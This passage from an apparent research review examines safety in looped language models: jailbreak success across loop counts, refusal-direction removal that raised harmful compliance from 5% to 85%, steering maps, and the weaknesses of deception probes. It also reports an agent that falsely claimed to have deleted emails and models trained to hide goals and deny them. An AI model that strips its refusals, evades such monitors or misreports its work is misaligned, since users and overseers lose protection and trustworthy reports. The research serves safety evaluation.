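| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks | HarmBench | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain | Qwen3Guard | 36.1% | 9.0% | 11.7% | not run |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain | HarmBench | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
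| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks | HarmBench | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

On plain requests, the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that Ouro-1.4B becomes safer between two and four loops, and that Ouro-2.6B becomes much safer between one and two loops, then slightly less safe at three. The absolute rates differ, as one would expect from studies that used different requests, judges and instructions to the model.

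The clearest disagreement on plain requests is about Ouro-1.4B at one loop, where Wang and colleagues find about the same risk as at four. Garbled answers could explain much of the disagreement, because a classifier that finds nothing useful in such an answer counts it as safe, whereas Azizi and colleagues exclude it. For the released Huginn at two loops, this filter left only 42 of 260 answers and raised measured compliance from 38% to 90.5%. The unfiltered figure measures how often users would receive harmful help, while the filtered figure measures how often the model complies when its answer is coherent.

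In Ouro-1.4B, the trend reverses under jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks' success rate rises from 49% at two loops to 61% at four. In Ouro-2.6B, most of the rise comes between one loop and two. Perhaps a model needs several loops to follow a complicated prompt, including one designed to mislead it. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation or measure whether the one-loop model was too weak to produce the requested material.

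Jailbreaks don't always work better with more loops. Azizi and colleagues tested the same small set of jailbreak prompts at every loop count. With the strongest prompt, harmful compliance in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was 72% at full depth and 83% at one loop. On Ouro-1.4B, one prompt reached 35% compliance at its most effective loop count and 15% at full depth, while another reached 72% and 70%. Wang and colleagues instead used attacks that adapt to the model, which may exploit abilities that appear only with more loops. The studies also used different judges and filters, so the type of attack may not fully explain their different results.

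Refusing plain requests and resisting attacks are different properties. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) shows for four ordinary models that a refusal can coexist with a substantial probability of harmful continuations. More loops could make Ouro more likely to refuse a plain request while leaving, or even adding, ways around that refusal. An operator who changes the loop count therefore has to retest both refusal of plain requests and resistance to attacks.

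Wang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks aimed at one loop count often work at another. On Ouro-1.4B, the most effective method succeeded in 74% of cases at the intended count and in 55% at the other counts. Randomly varying the loop count would therefore be a weak defence.

### Separate parameters for each loop

Standard safety training left large differences between loop counts. One method Wang and colleagues tested, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, jailbreaks succeeded against Ouro-1.4B 2.7% of the time at two loops and 35.4% at four. An evaluation of jailbreaks at two loops alone would have made the model look almost immune, without revealing that the success rate was low because the model refused too readily. At two loops, it also refused 63% of harmless prompts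 that merely sounded dangerous.

The researchers' own method, SafeBridge, gives loops 2, 3 and 4 separate parameters. For loop $d$ and physical layer $k$, it changes the layer's output $u$ to

$$z_{d,k} = u_{d,k} \odot [1 + \tanh(a_{d,k})] + b_{d,k}$$

The vector $a$ rescales each entry of the state by a factor between 0 and 2, and $b$ shifts it. Both start at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. Training can then make each layer behave a little differently in each loop, although the layer uses the same main weights in every loop.

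SafeBridge also adds a direct connection from the state after loop 2 to later loops, because loop 2 was relatively safe in the models they started from. In Ouro-1.4B, the state after loop 3 or 4 becomes

$$h_d = \mathrm{Norm}\left(z_d + \tanh(v_d) \odot h_2\right)$$

where $z_d$ is the output of the last layer and $v_d$ is a learned vector that sets how much of $h_2$ to add. In Ouro-2.6B, only loop 3 receives this connection. The additions are tiny: for Ouro-1.4B, three loops with 24 layers and two vectors of 2,048 numbers each, plus two connection vectors, make 299,008 parameters. That is about 0.02% of the model. Training also updates the shared weights.

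SafeBridge's training objective also differs from DPO's. Of the 73,907 answer pairs in the training data, 32,656 contain two unsafe answers. For these pairs, DPO still makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. SafeBridge uses a safety label for each answer to make safe answers more likely and unsafe ones less likely, regardless of which answer is marked as preferred. It puts extra weight on the loops that perform worst and adds a penalty when a loop is less safe than the one before it.

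The table shows attack success averaged over all loop counts. "Supervised" training, the starting point for the methods below it, uses example answers.

| Training | Ouro-1.4B, plain | Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks | Ouro-2.6B, plain | Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 65.7% |
| Supervised | 21.2% | 23.8% | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| DPO at the last loop | 17.7% | 21.1% | 37.4% | 44.9% |
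| DPO at all four loops | 19.6% | 21.9% | 39.4% | 45.2% |
| SafeBridge | 3.9% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 9.9% |

On one benchmark, attacks on Ouro-1.4B succeeded 4.4% of the time on average with the full method. Removing one part at a time raised the rate to 20.8% without the loss based on safety labels, 15.4% without the per-loop scales and shifts, and 7.7% without the connection from loop 2. The separate parameters for each loop clearly help, but much of the improvement over DPO comes from training with labels that mark which answers are safe.

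Wang and colleagues prepared one collection of jailbreaks for each model size and reused it for every trained version, so the large reduction doesn't show how well SafeBridge withstands attacks aimed at it specifically. The classifier may also have overcounted the other methods' failures. In one published example, the DPO model at four loops outlined a harmful answer, identified the outline as breaking its rules, and refused. The classifier counted this as a successful attack because the outline was visible.

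SafeBridge also works better at some loop counts than at others. Loop 1 has no parameters of its own and no direct safety training. With one loop, Ouro-1.4B still answered 15% of plain harmful requests, compared with 0.25% with four. With two loops, it answered only 0.3% of them but refused 52% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 8% before training. The paper fairly describes SafeBridge's refusal of harmless prompts as comparable to that of other safety methods, but those methods also refused many harmless prompts at two loops.

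Wang and colleagues found that DPO at all four loops brought no improvement over DPO at the last loop, while Azizi and colleagues found a benefit from random-loop training. These results may not conflict, because the two experiments measured different things. Azizi and colleagues found that both forms of training made harmful compliance rare at every loop count, and that the benefit of random loops appeared in how models treated harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues do not report refusal rates on harmless prompts for DPO at all four loops, so they could have missed a similar benefit.

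SafeBridge removes some of the regularity that probes get from shared weights. The shift $b_{d,k}$ acts like a steering vector learned for one execution step, and the scale can rotate a direction by stretching some entries more than others. A harm probe fitted before SafeBridge training would need retesting on every loop.

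## Experiments that change the state: steering, removal and patching

Experiments that change a model's state can explain refusals, which probes alone can't do because a model can help with a request even when a probe on its state marks the request as harmful. Removing a direction tests whether a behaviour depends on it, adding the direction tests whether it can produce the behaviour, and patching tests whether the answer changes as predicted.

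### Removing and adding the refusal direction

Azizi and colleagues tested the full-depth refusal direction on three Ouro models. They removed it from the state at four loops and counted refusals of harmful prompts. In a separate experiment, they added it to the state at one loop and measured the refusal gap.

| Model | Refuses harmful, 4 loops | After removal | Refusal gap, 1 loop | After addition |
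|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 95% | 13% | −10 points | −5 points |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 98% | 75% | −17 points | +22 points |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 95% | 89% | +35 points | +37 points |

In Ouro-1.4B, removing one direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 85%. The judge found real help in those answers, so the edit had not simply broken the model. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 15% to 5%. At full depth, this model's refusals therefore depend heavily on that direction, which probe scores could not have shown.

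The two Thinking models still refused most harmful prompts. Perhaps they have other ways to refuse, or later computation restores what the edit removed. Azizi and colleagues write that removal has a larger effect on more fragile models, but their loop-count results don't quite fit that. With only one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking lost more of its refusal gap than Ouro-1.4B did, yet removal affected Ouro-1.4B far more.

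Removing the direction at four loops also can't show what a model lacks at one loop. Adding it tests that more directly. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, addition raised refusals of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% and of harmless ones from 49% to 69%, so the gap between the two rates rose 39 points, from −17 to 22. A random vector of the same length raised the gap to −5, so about 12 of the 39 points could come from adding any vector of that length. The other 27 are evidence that this particular direction carries refusal.

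In the other two models, adding the direction raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed. Adding the same vector to every state makes these models refuse more often but doesn't help them decide which requests to refuse. Even in the successful case, the model refused more than two thirds of harmless requests. Azizi and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as a test of mechanism and look to training for a fix.

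Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gained only two points from the addition, although its one-loop and full-depth directions agree best. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gained the most, despite much weaker agreement. The larger model had less to gain because it still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts fairly well at one loop. The one-loop figures are also unstable. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking started this experiment with a gap of −17 points but had a gap of +13 in the main loop-count comparison.

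Looping may not have caused the two failures. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier steering research that found a fixed vector can work on some inputs but fail, weaken or reverse on others.

### What later loops do to an edit

How long an edit lasts depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* computed a direction for a word, such as the name of a country, then added it to the state, removed it, or swapped it with another word's direction. In Ouro-2.6B, the edit had to cover every remaining loop, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. Finding no effect after editing one early loop is therefore weak evidence that Ouro doesn't use the direction.

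In Huginn, the effect of an edit lasted only about two loops, and editing only near the end worked exactly as well as editing throughout. Experiments on the path that supplies the prompt again showed that early edits are lost because Huginn keeps recomputing its content from the prompt. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a single addition fades if each loop shrinks it.

A model may also process content it computed itself differently from content that researchers insert. Huginn could put its own intermediate content into words on request in 98% of cases, but named inserted content in none of 97 cases. Ouro could name some inserted content. The researchers link this to Ouro's training, which applied a loss after every loop, though the two models differ in many other ways.

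In one case, the same study found that removing one direction had no effect but removing ten did. A model can spread the same content over several directions, so a weak effect from removing one doesn't prove that the content is unused. This caution applies to the two Thinking models above.

Kirin tried to steer a further-trained version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking towards correct answers. On logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored the correct answer above an incorrect one 74% of the time, before either answer had stated a conclusion. Steering along directions from probes did not improve the answers, and neither did branching from perturbed states, using more loops on questions that seemed hard, or training a small adapter to respond to a direction.

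The steering directions came from earlier probes, not the one that scored 74%, so Kirin didn't test the same direction for both reading and steering. Kirin also limits the negative result to the methods, strengths and sample sizes in the study. Still, correctness may be harder to steer than refusal. A model can refuse with a stock sentence, but a correct answer to a logic question requires the right sequence of deductions, and there is no reason to expect one added vector to supply it.

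### Choosing the next step with a learned map

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* replaces the fixed vector with a map whose effect depends on the state. The main experiment uses the study's six-loop graph model, on graphs with ten nodes. The researchers froze its weights, took the state after loop 6, and ran one more loop with a learned map in front of it:

$$h_7 = F(J(h_6)), \qquad J(h) = h(D + AB) + b$$

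Here $F$ is the shared block and $J$ is the map. A token's state has 256 numbers. $D$ rescales each number separately, $AB$ mixes them through a bottleneck of 48 numbers, and $b$ is a fixed shift. If $D + AB$ were the identity matrix, $J$ would only add $b$ to the state, as ordinary steering with a fixed vector does.

The researchers trained one map to make the extra loop advance one hop past the eight-hop answer, and another to make it advance two. If the links run in a circle from node 0 to node 9 and back to 0, and the walk starts at node 0, the eight-hop answer is node 8. The extra loop should then give node 9 with the one-hop map and node 0 with the two-hop map.

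On graphs that neither the model nor the maps had seen in training, the extra loop gave the one-hop target 48.2% of the time without a map and 99.6% with the one-hop map. With the two-hop map, it gave the two-hop target 98.2% of the time. A linear change to the input can thus make the same weights carry out a different step from the same starting state.

The map is unlikely to have learned to find the answer by itself, because it treats every token separately and so can't look up a link written at another position in the prompt. The frozen block has to do that. In a later test with two successive maps, accuracy was 0.7% when the answer was read straight after the second map, before the block ran, and 78.9% when it was read after the block.

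In a similar experiment, researchers turned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, into a looped one by repeating all its layers. They adapted it to tasks such as repeated doubling and then fitted a map. On requests for five to eight steps, accuracy was 89.7% with four more loops and the map, 28.6% with four more loops but no map, and 31.3% with four more applications of the map without the model's layers.

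### Using the maps in sequence

If the map only set how far the block advances, it should work equally well on a state produced by an earlier steered loop. The researchers tested this by applying two maps in a row, with one loop after each, and then repeated the test on models from five training runs. The table gives the accuracy of the final node, and its second column shows how far each model usually advanced per loop without a map.

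| Training run | Hops per loop, no map | One, then one | One, then two | Two, then one | Two, then two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, then stops | 22.8% | 12.1% | 47.0% | 97.8% |
| 4 | irregular | 83.2% | 41.8% | 56.6% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 2, then stops | 17.7% | 6.7% | 29.9% | 84.6% |
| 6 | 2, later 1 | 93.6% | 65.0% | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| 7 | 2, then stops | 19.8% | 9.2% | 26.6% | 91.7% |

The main results come from run 6, where the order of the maps matters. Applying the one-hop map and then the two-hop map reaches the right node less often than the reverse order, although both should end three hops along. The first steered loop evidently changes more of the state than the position, and some of those other changes interfere with the next map.

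The result varied between runs. Runs 3, 5 and 7, which naturally moved two hops per loop, handled two successive two-hop maps well but two one-hop maps badly. Run 6, which naturally used both step sizes, was the most flexible. A steering design that works on one trained model may therefore fail on another with the same architecture and training data.

Control also weakened quickly over successive loops. In run 6, repeated use of the one-hop map was 56.3% accurate on the third steered loop, and repeated use of the two-hop map was 23.6% accurate. By the eighth loop, mixed sequences of the two maps were 10.1% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten nodes. This was slightly worse than running the same loops with no map, which scored 16.2%. Always repeating the original eight-hop answer scored 17.1%, because some walks return to that node.

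### Patching where attention looks

The researchers examined the attention layers to explain how a map changes the next step. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head's output is $\alpha V$, the sum of the tokens' value vectors $V$ weighted by the head's attention pattern $\alpha$.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which also studies looped transformers, warns that copying a whole state from one run to another may carry over several properties at once, including the state's content and how far the computation has progressed. Such a swap can't separate their effects. Replacing only the attention pattern is a narrower change.

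Suppose run 1 is at node C, and its graph has a link from C to D. Run 2 is at node A, and its graph has links from A to B and from C to E. Without patching, run 2 outputs B. If we patch in only run 1's attention pattern, run 2 should attend to the link that starts at C in its own graph and output E. If we patch in the head's full output from run 1, run 2 should output D.

| Patch into run 2 | Predicted answer | Small graph models | Ouro-2.6B |
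|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Full output of the head | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

The percentages show how often each model gave the predicted answer. A patch that only damaged the model would cause errors, but it would not switch the answer to E in one case and D in the other. A probe that decoded "C" from the state could not have distinguished these two roles.

In the small models, the researchers also swapped patterns between runs steered by the one-hop map and runs steered by the two-hop map. Runs steered by the one-hop map gave the two-hop answer 0.1% of the time with their own patterns and 65.9% of the time with patterns from the two-hop runs. The reverse swap raised one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures are averages over three models that were not a random sample of training runs, since the researchers chose them because they naturally took both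 one-hop and two-hop steps.

### The same test on Ouro

For Ouro-2.6B, the researchers rewrote the graph as ten sentences about people passing a letter. The model had to name the person holding the letter after a given number of steps. They first fine-tuned Ouro on requests for one to four steps. Then they froze its weights and trained a map on requests for one to eight steps, applying it before loops 2, 3 and 4. The map had no bottleneck and about 4.2 million parameters.

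On 256 new requests for eight steps, the frozen model got none right without the map and 251 right with it. When the researchers ran the model without the map but gave 16 attention heads in loop 4 their patterns from the steered run, it got 248 right. Giving the steered run the patterns from the unsteered one reduced its score from 251 to zero.

Four controls also scored zero: copying the steered run's values without its attention patterns, using patterns from an unrelated set of sentences, inserting loop 2's patterns into loop 4, and patching 16 other heads in the same layers. For this task, nearly all of the map's effect on the answer passes through the attention patterns of a few heads in the last loop. In the small models, patterns from the steered run raised one-hop accuracy from 39.2% to only 61.6%, while the map itself reached 99.7%, so other parts of the state mattered too.

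The Ouro experiment used only one fine-tuned model and one map, and the map's training included requests for eight steps. The researchers could not confirm that the test sentences were absent from the model's fine-tuning data, although memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the model scored zero without the map. The patched patterns had to come from a steered run, so patching explains the steering but can't replace it.

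An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a query, a vector from the current token, with a key from each earlier token. In another test, the researchers replaced the queries in three layers of Ouro's last loop, which reduced the number of correct answers from 251 to 2. Restoring the outputs of the same 16 heads recovered all 249 lost answers, while restoring 16 neighbouring heads recovered none.

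*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) patches queries to study how Ouro answers two-hop questions. In its main experiment, loop 1 receives the queries that the last prompt token would have in loop 3, while earlier tokens keep their loop 1 values. This tests whether an early loop can retrieve the answer when given the later loop's queries. The researchers fixed the loops, token position and layers in advance. They didn't measure whether the patch causes errors on questions that the model already answered correctly in loop 1, which matters for using it as a repair.

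### What training makes available to steering

The differences between training runs suggest that a map can trigger only steps the model has already learned. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* tests this with five pairs of small models. Both models in a pair started with the same weights and saw the same examples, but one was trained only on the final answer, while the other was also trained to name the next node after each loop. The researchers then fitted maps to both models in the same way.

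| Training of the model | One-hop map | Two-hop map |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Loss after every loop | 100% | 13.2% |

Training on every intermediate node made one-hop steps easy to steer and two-hop steps hard. The researchers found a similar contrast in Ouro with a word puzzle in which each step deletes a pair of opposites. They trained two versions of the model on the first four deletions, then fitted maps for up to eight. On deletions five to eight, the version trained only on final answers reached 98.0% with its map, while the version trained on a fixed sequence of one deletion per loop reached 7.8%.

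Another kind of map might still succeed where this one failed. But if refusal works in a similar way, steering could make a model refuse selectively at one loop only if the shared block had learned a suitable computation for that state. This would fit both the mixed results of adding the refusal direction and the benefit of safety training at random loop counts, but no experiment has yet tested the connection.

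### Steering beyond the loops used for fitting

The eight-loop test was severe because the researchers had fitted each map for a single extra loop. They also trained maps for repeated use and then ran those for longer.

| Task | Range used to fit the map | Test range | With map | Without map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph walk, eight nodes | 1–16 loops | 9–16 | 97.4% | 12.5% |
| | | 17–32 | 35.1% | 12.5% |
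| Chains of relations | 4–16 loops | 4–16 | 99.9% | 2.5% |
| | | 17–24 | 42.9% | 1.5% |
| | | 25–32 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Parity of a string of bits | 20–40 loops | 101–500 | 73.7% | 45.1% |
| | | 505–1,000 | 36.4% | 47.6% |

Each map eventually fails beyond its training range, but not immediately. On the chains of relations, accuracy was still 97.8% at 18 loops and 85.7% at 19. The maps may therefore be usable slightly outside the fitted loop counts, though how far outside would need to be measured for each model and task.

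The parity figures come from the most successful of three models. Over 101 to 500 loops, the map improved accuracy by 29 points in that model, 20 in another and only 1 in the third. Beyond 500 loops, the map reduced the most successful model's accuracy.

In the parity and relation tasks, a higher loop count also meant a longer input, so either could have caused those failures. Only the graph walk kept the input fixed while the loop count rose. Accuracy fell in all 12 models tested on it, which makes it the clearest evidence that a map can fail because of the loop count alone.

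### Fixed vectors, separate vectors and learned maps

A fixed vector, a separate vector for each loop, and a learned map each make different assumptions about what stays the same when the loop count changes.

| Design | What has to hold | Evidence at other loop counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | The direction has the same effect in every loop and on every input | A direction from four loops, added at one loop, improved the refusal gap clearly in one of three Ouro models |
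| Vector for each loop | The operator runs only loops for which a vector exists | SafeBridge trained shifts for loops 2 to 4; loop 1 remained weaker, and loops beyond 4 have none |
| Learned map | The model has learned the desired step, and the states resemble those used for fitting | Maps worked slightly beyond their fitted range and then failed |

The fixed vector is the easiest to apply at a new loop count, but it also carries the most risk of misuse because an operator can apply it even where its direction or strength no longer fits. If the vector acts on every loop, the total change also depends on the loop count, according to the accumulation formula given earlier.

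Using a separate vector for each loop lets the steering direction change between loops. An operator who lowers Ouro's loop count from four to two can keep using the vectors for loops 1 and 2. But if the researchers chose the four vectors for their combined effect, the first two may not be enough. SafeBridge is the closest tested example of this design for safety.

A learned map's output can depend on the state, so one map can push different prompts in different directions. It needs more training data than a vector and can overfit more easily. All the tests of repeated maps used tasks with one correct answer after every loop. For refusal, nobody knows what the right state would be after loop 2, for example, so a researcher would have to train the map on the model's final behaviour.

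A different approach recalculates the steering on every loop. In *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026) decode a prediction from the current state and use its probabilities to steer the next update, without retraining the model. They tested the method on three small recurrent puzzle solvers, each on Sudoku and mazes. It clearly improved four of the six combinations and slightly improved a fifth.

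Such feedback could in principle run at any loop count because it doesn't use a stored vector for each loop, but the early predictions must be informative. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's predictions after one loop usually favoured complying with harmful prompts, so feedback from them could push the model further towards complying.

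## Deception detectors and what moving them to looped models requires

Deception detectors are probes that estimate from a model's state whether the model is lying. Researchers developed them on ordinary models, and as of October 2026 no published work appears to have tested one on a looped language model. The closest evidence comes from probes for other properties. Azizi and colleagues' harm probes work almost as well after one loop as at full depth, and Kirin's answer-quality probes transfer well between Ouro's later loops. These results may not carry over to deception, and deception probes do not always work well even on ordinary models.

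### How a deception probe is built

A deception probe needs training examples that differ only in whether the model is being deceptive. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) uses pairs of instructions in which one tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The paper inserts the same factual sentence as the model's reply to both. Since the replies are identical, a probe that reads activations only at the reply tokens has to rely on how the instruction changed those activations.

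Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the remaining steps for their version, which uses the ordinary model Gemma 2 9B, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They record the state at layer 20 for every token of the reply except the last five, and train a logistic probe on these states to tell the two instructions apart. The probe therefore receives the states for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that make the sentence true or false. A new reply's score is the average of its token scores. Other detectors use the highest token score, which helps catch a single lie in a long text but makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer.

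The last step is to set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill et al. chose the score that only 1% of ordinary chat replies exceeded. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies at that threshold, and its AUCs on their test sets were between 0.96 and 0.999. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. Ordinary chat replies are also easy to distinguish from deceptive ones, because few of them resemble lies.

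### Different lies, different directions

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which of these choices matters most. The wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The figure for layers covers only layers 20, 25 and 31, so it doesn't show that layer choice is unimportant in general.

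They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset reached 0.797. That last figure is a ceiling, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the probes. The probe chosen on half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

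On one dataset, in which models contradict facts they know because of pressure in the prompt, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374, meaning it usually scored honest replies higher than deceptive ones. A probe for lying under pressure reached 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the states separate honest from deceptive replies, but the standard probe uses the wrong direction for some kinds of lie.

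In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found even stronger reversals when they varied the layer. They trained logistic probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of its depth and tested them on four kinds of lie. They trained the "fresh probe" in the table on each test dataset, at the end of a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. It reads a different token from the other probe, so it gives only a rough ceiling.

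| What the model lies about | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Fresh probe at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity or properties | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Its answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Probing at a deeper layer improved detection of the first two kinds of lie and made no difference for the fourth, but it turned a usable probe for the third into a reversed one. Moustafa and colleagues had chosen 66% depth because Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked in the middle and fell slightly towards the end. The new results cover only two depths and have no significance tests, so small differences in the table mean little, but the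 third probe's fall from 0.64 to 0.31 is hard to dismiss as noise.

Superficial changes can also make deception probes fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with eight changes of writing style. According to Kumar, such probes score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but are very fragile when the data change.

### More training data and more expressive probes

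In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome these failures with a large dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, labelled by whether the model makes a statement it believes to be false. In most transcripts, someone asks the model a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers insert "Yes" or "No" as the reply. In nearly all the training examples, the transcript itself shows which reply is the lie.

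The probes read six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest detector averages the scores of six linear probes, one trained on each layer. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that learns to combine information across tokens and layers. To check a model in use, the researchers ask it a follow-up question, insert each of two replies, and subtract the probe's score for one reply from its score for the other. Subtracting removes some of the topic's influence on the result.

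The researchers tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They had instructed some of the agents to pursue a hidden side task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the strongest probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold on the same data they used to measure detection, so a deployed monitor might not keep its false-alarm rate at 1%.

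A harder test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Whether a given denial is a lie therefore depends on which model makes it. The axial probe had AUCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of these models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. Its AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. This fits their explanation, but nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so almost any failure of the probe could be explained the same way.

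The axial probe had a median AUC of 0.908 over the eight models. A baseline that needs no probe did about as well, at 0.913, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying the lie. A new probe for a looped model should therefore have to beat this baseline at the same loop count.

### A high AUC and few detections

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested agents for deception that nobody had told them to commit. The agents carried out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox, under pressure from things like a manager's order, a corrupted file or a query limit. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. Another language model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled the misleading reports.

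The researchers then ran the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its layer 27. The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini. The table shows how many of the 37 deceptive transcripts it caught.

| False alarms on neutral turns | Deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

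A detector with an AUC of 0.979 can still miss four out of five lies, because AUC averages over all thresholds and a monitor uses only one. The detection rates are also imprecise because they come from 37 cases, so the 95% interval around 18.9% runs from about 9% to 34%.

The two columns use different units. Zhang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate per turn but counted detections per transcript, scoring each transcript by its highest-scoring token. The benchmark's transcripts averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts, and a 2% rate about 28%. The probe read GLM's states while GLM processed text that Gemini had written. It may have detected a report that contradicts earlier tool output, which is useful for monitoring but doesn't show that a probe can detect a model's own intention to deceive.

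### Choosing an execution step

In a looped model, choosing a layer by its share of total depth selects a different execution step at each loop count. The table applies the rule of Hollinsworth and colleagues to Ouro-1.4B, which has 96 execution steps at four loops and 48 at two.

| Share of total depth | Run of four loops | Run of two loops |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | layer 5, loop 2 | layer 14, loop 1 |
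| 42% | layer 16, loop 2 | layer 20, loop 1 |
| 54% | layer 4, loop 3 | layer 2, loop 2 |
| 66% | layer 15, loop 3 | layer 8, loop 2 |
| 78% | layer 3, loop 4 | layer 13, loop 2 |
| 90% | layer 14, loop 4 | layer 19, loop 2 |

The two columns share no positions, so six probes trained with four loops would all read positions they weren't trained on when the model runs two. The alternative is to apply the percentages to the 24 physical layers and read the same six layers in every loop. The positions then stay fixed, but the number of readings falls from 24 with four loops to 12 with two.

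Kirin's results suggest that neither rule can replace a search over execution steps. A probe at layer 8 of the further-trained Ouro-2.6B picked the best of several candidate answers 40% of the time on loop 1, 56% on loop 2 and 63% on loop 3, against 28% by chance. By loop 3, this layer worked as well as the last layers on loop 4, though the usual advice to avoid early layers would have excluded it. In Huginn, a probe on the shared block's output improved from 33% after one loop to 44% after eight. When tested after the eighth loop, a probe trained after the first loop scored 9 points lower than one trained after the eighth.

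### Whether the training examples still count as lies

Changing the loop count can also invalidate the labels. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and a model that recalls a fact correctly at four loops may get it wrong at one. A probe trained at one loop with labels from four may therefore learn to detect mistakes instead of lies.

In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. They then gave the model a hint that pushed it towards a different answer. The check for consistent answers would help with looped models too, but researchers would have to repeat the neutral questions at every loop count and keep a separate list of valid questions for each.

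Changing the loop count also changes the text, because a model that runs fewer loops writes different replies. Researchers can separate the two effects by first running identical transcripts at every loop count, which changes only the states, and then letting the model write its own replies. Instruction pairs suit the first step because the researcher supplies the reply. But a model running one loop may not follow the instruction to be deceptive, so the difference a probe learns at four loops could be weak or absent at one.

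Small model size is another obstacle. Boxo and colleagues found that deception probes had chance accuracy in models of 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% accuracy in models above 7 billion. Every probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested was also far worse on the smallest model of each family. The looped models Ouro and Huginn have 1.4 to 3.5 billion parameters, so a deception probe that failed on them might also have failed on an ordinary model of the same size.

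### Setting a threshold for each loop

An operator can correct for scores that drift between loops by scoring honest examples at each loop and setting that loop's threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. This requires many honest examples but no examples of lies. With 1,000 honest replies, a 1% false-alarm rate means ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

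Some evidence suggests that Ouro's confidence drifts in this way. Olszowiec and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy when the model predicts the next token of a prompt. In the two Thinking models, the average gap grew from 0.13–0.14 after the first loop to 0.18–0.21 after the sixth. They measured the model's output, not a probe, but the results show that a given confidence value doesn't correspond to the same accuracy on every loop.

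### False alarms over many loops

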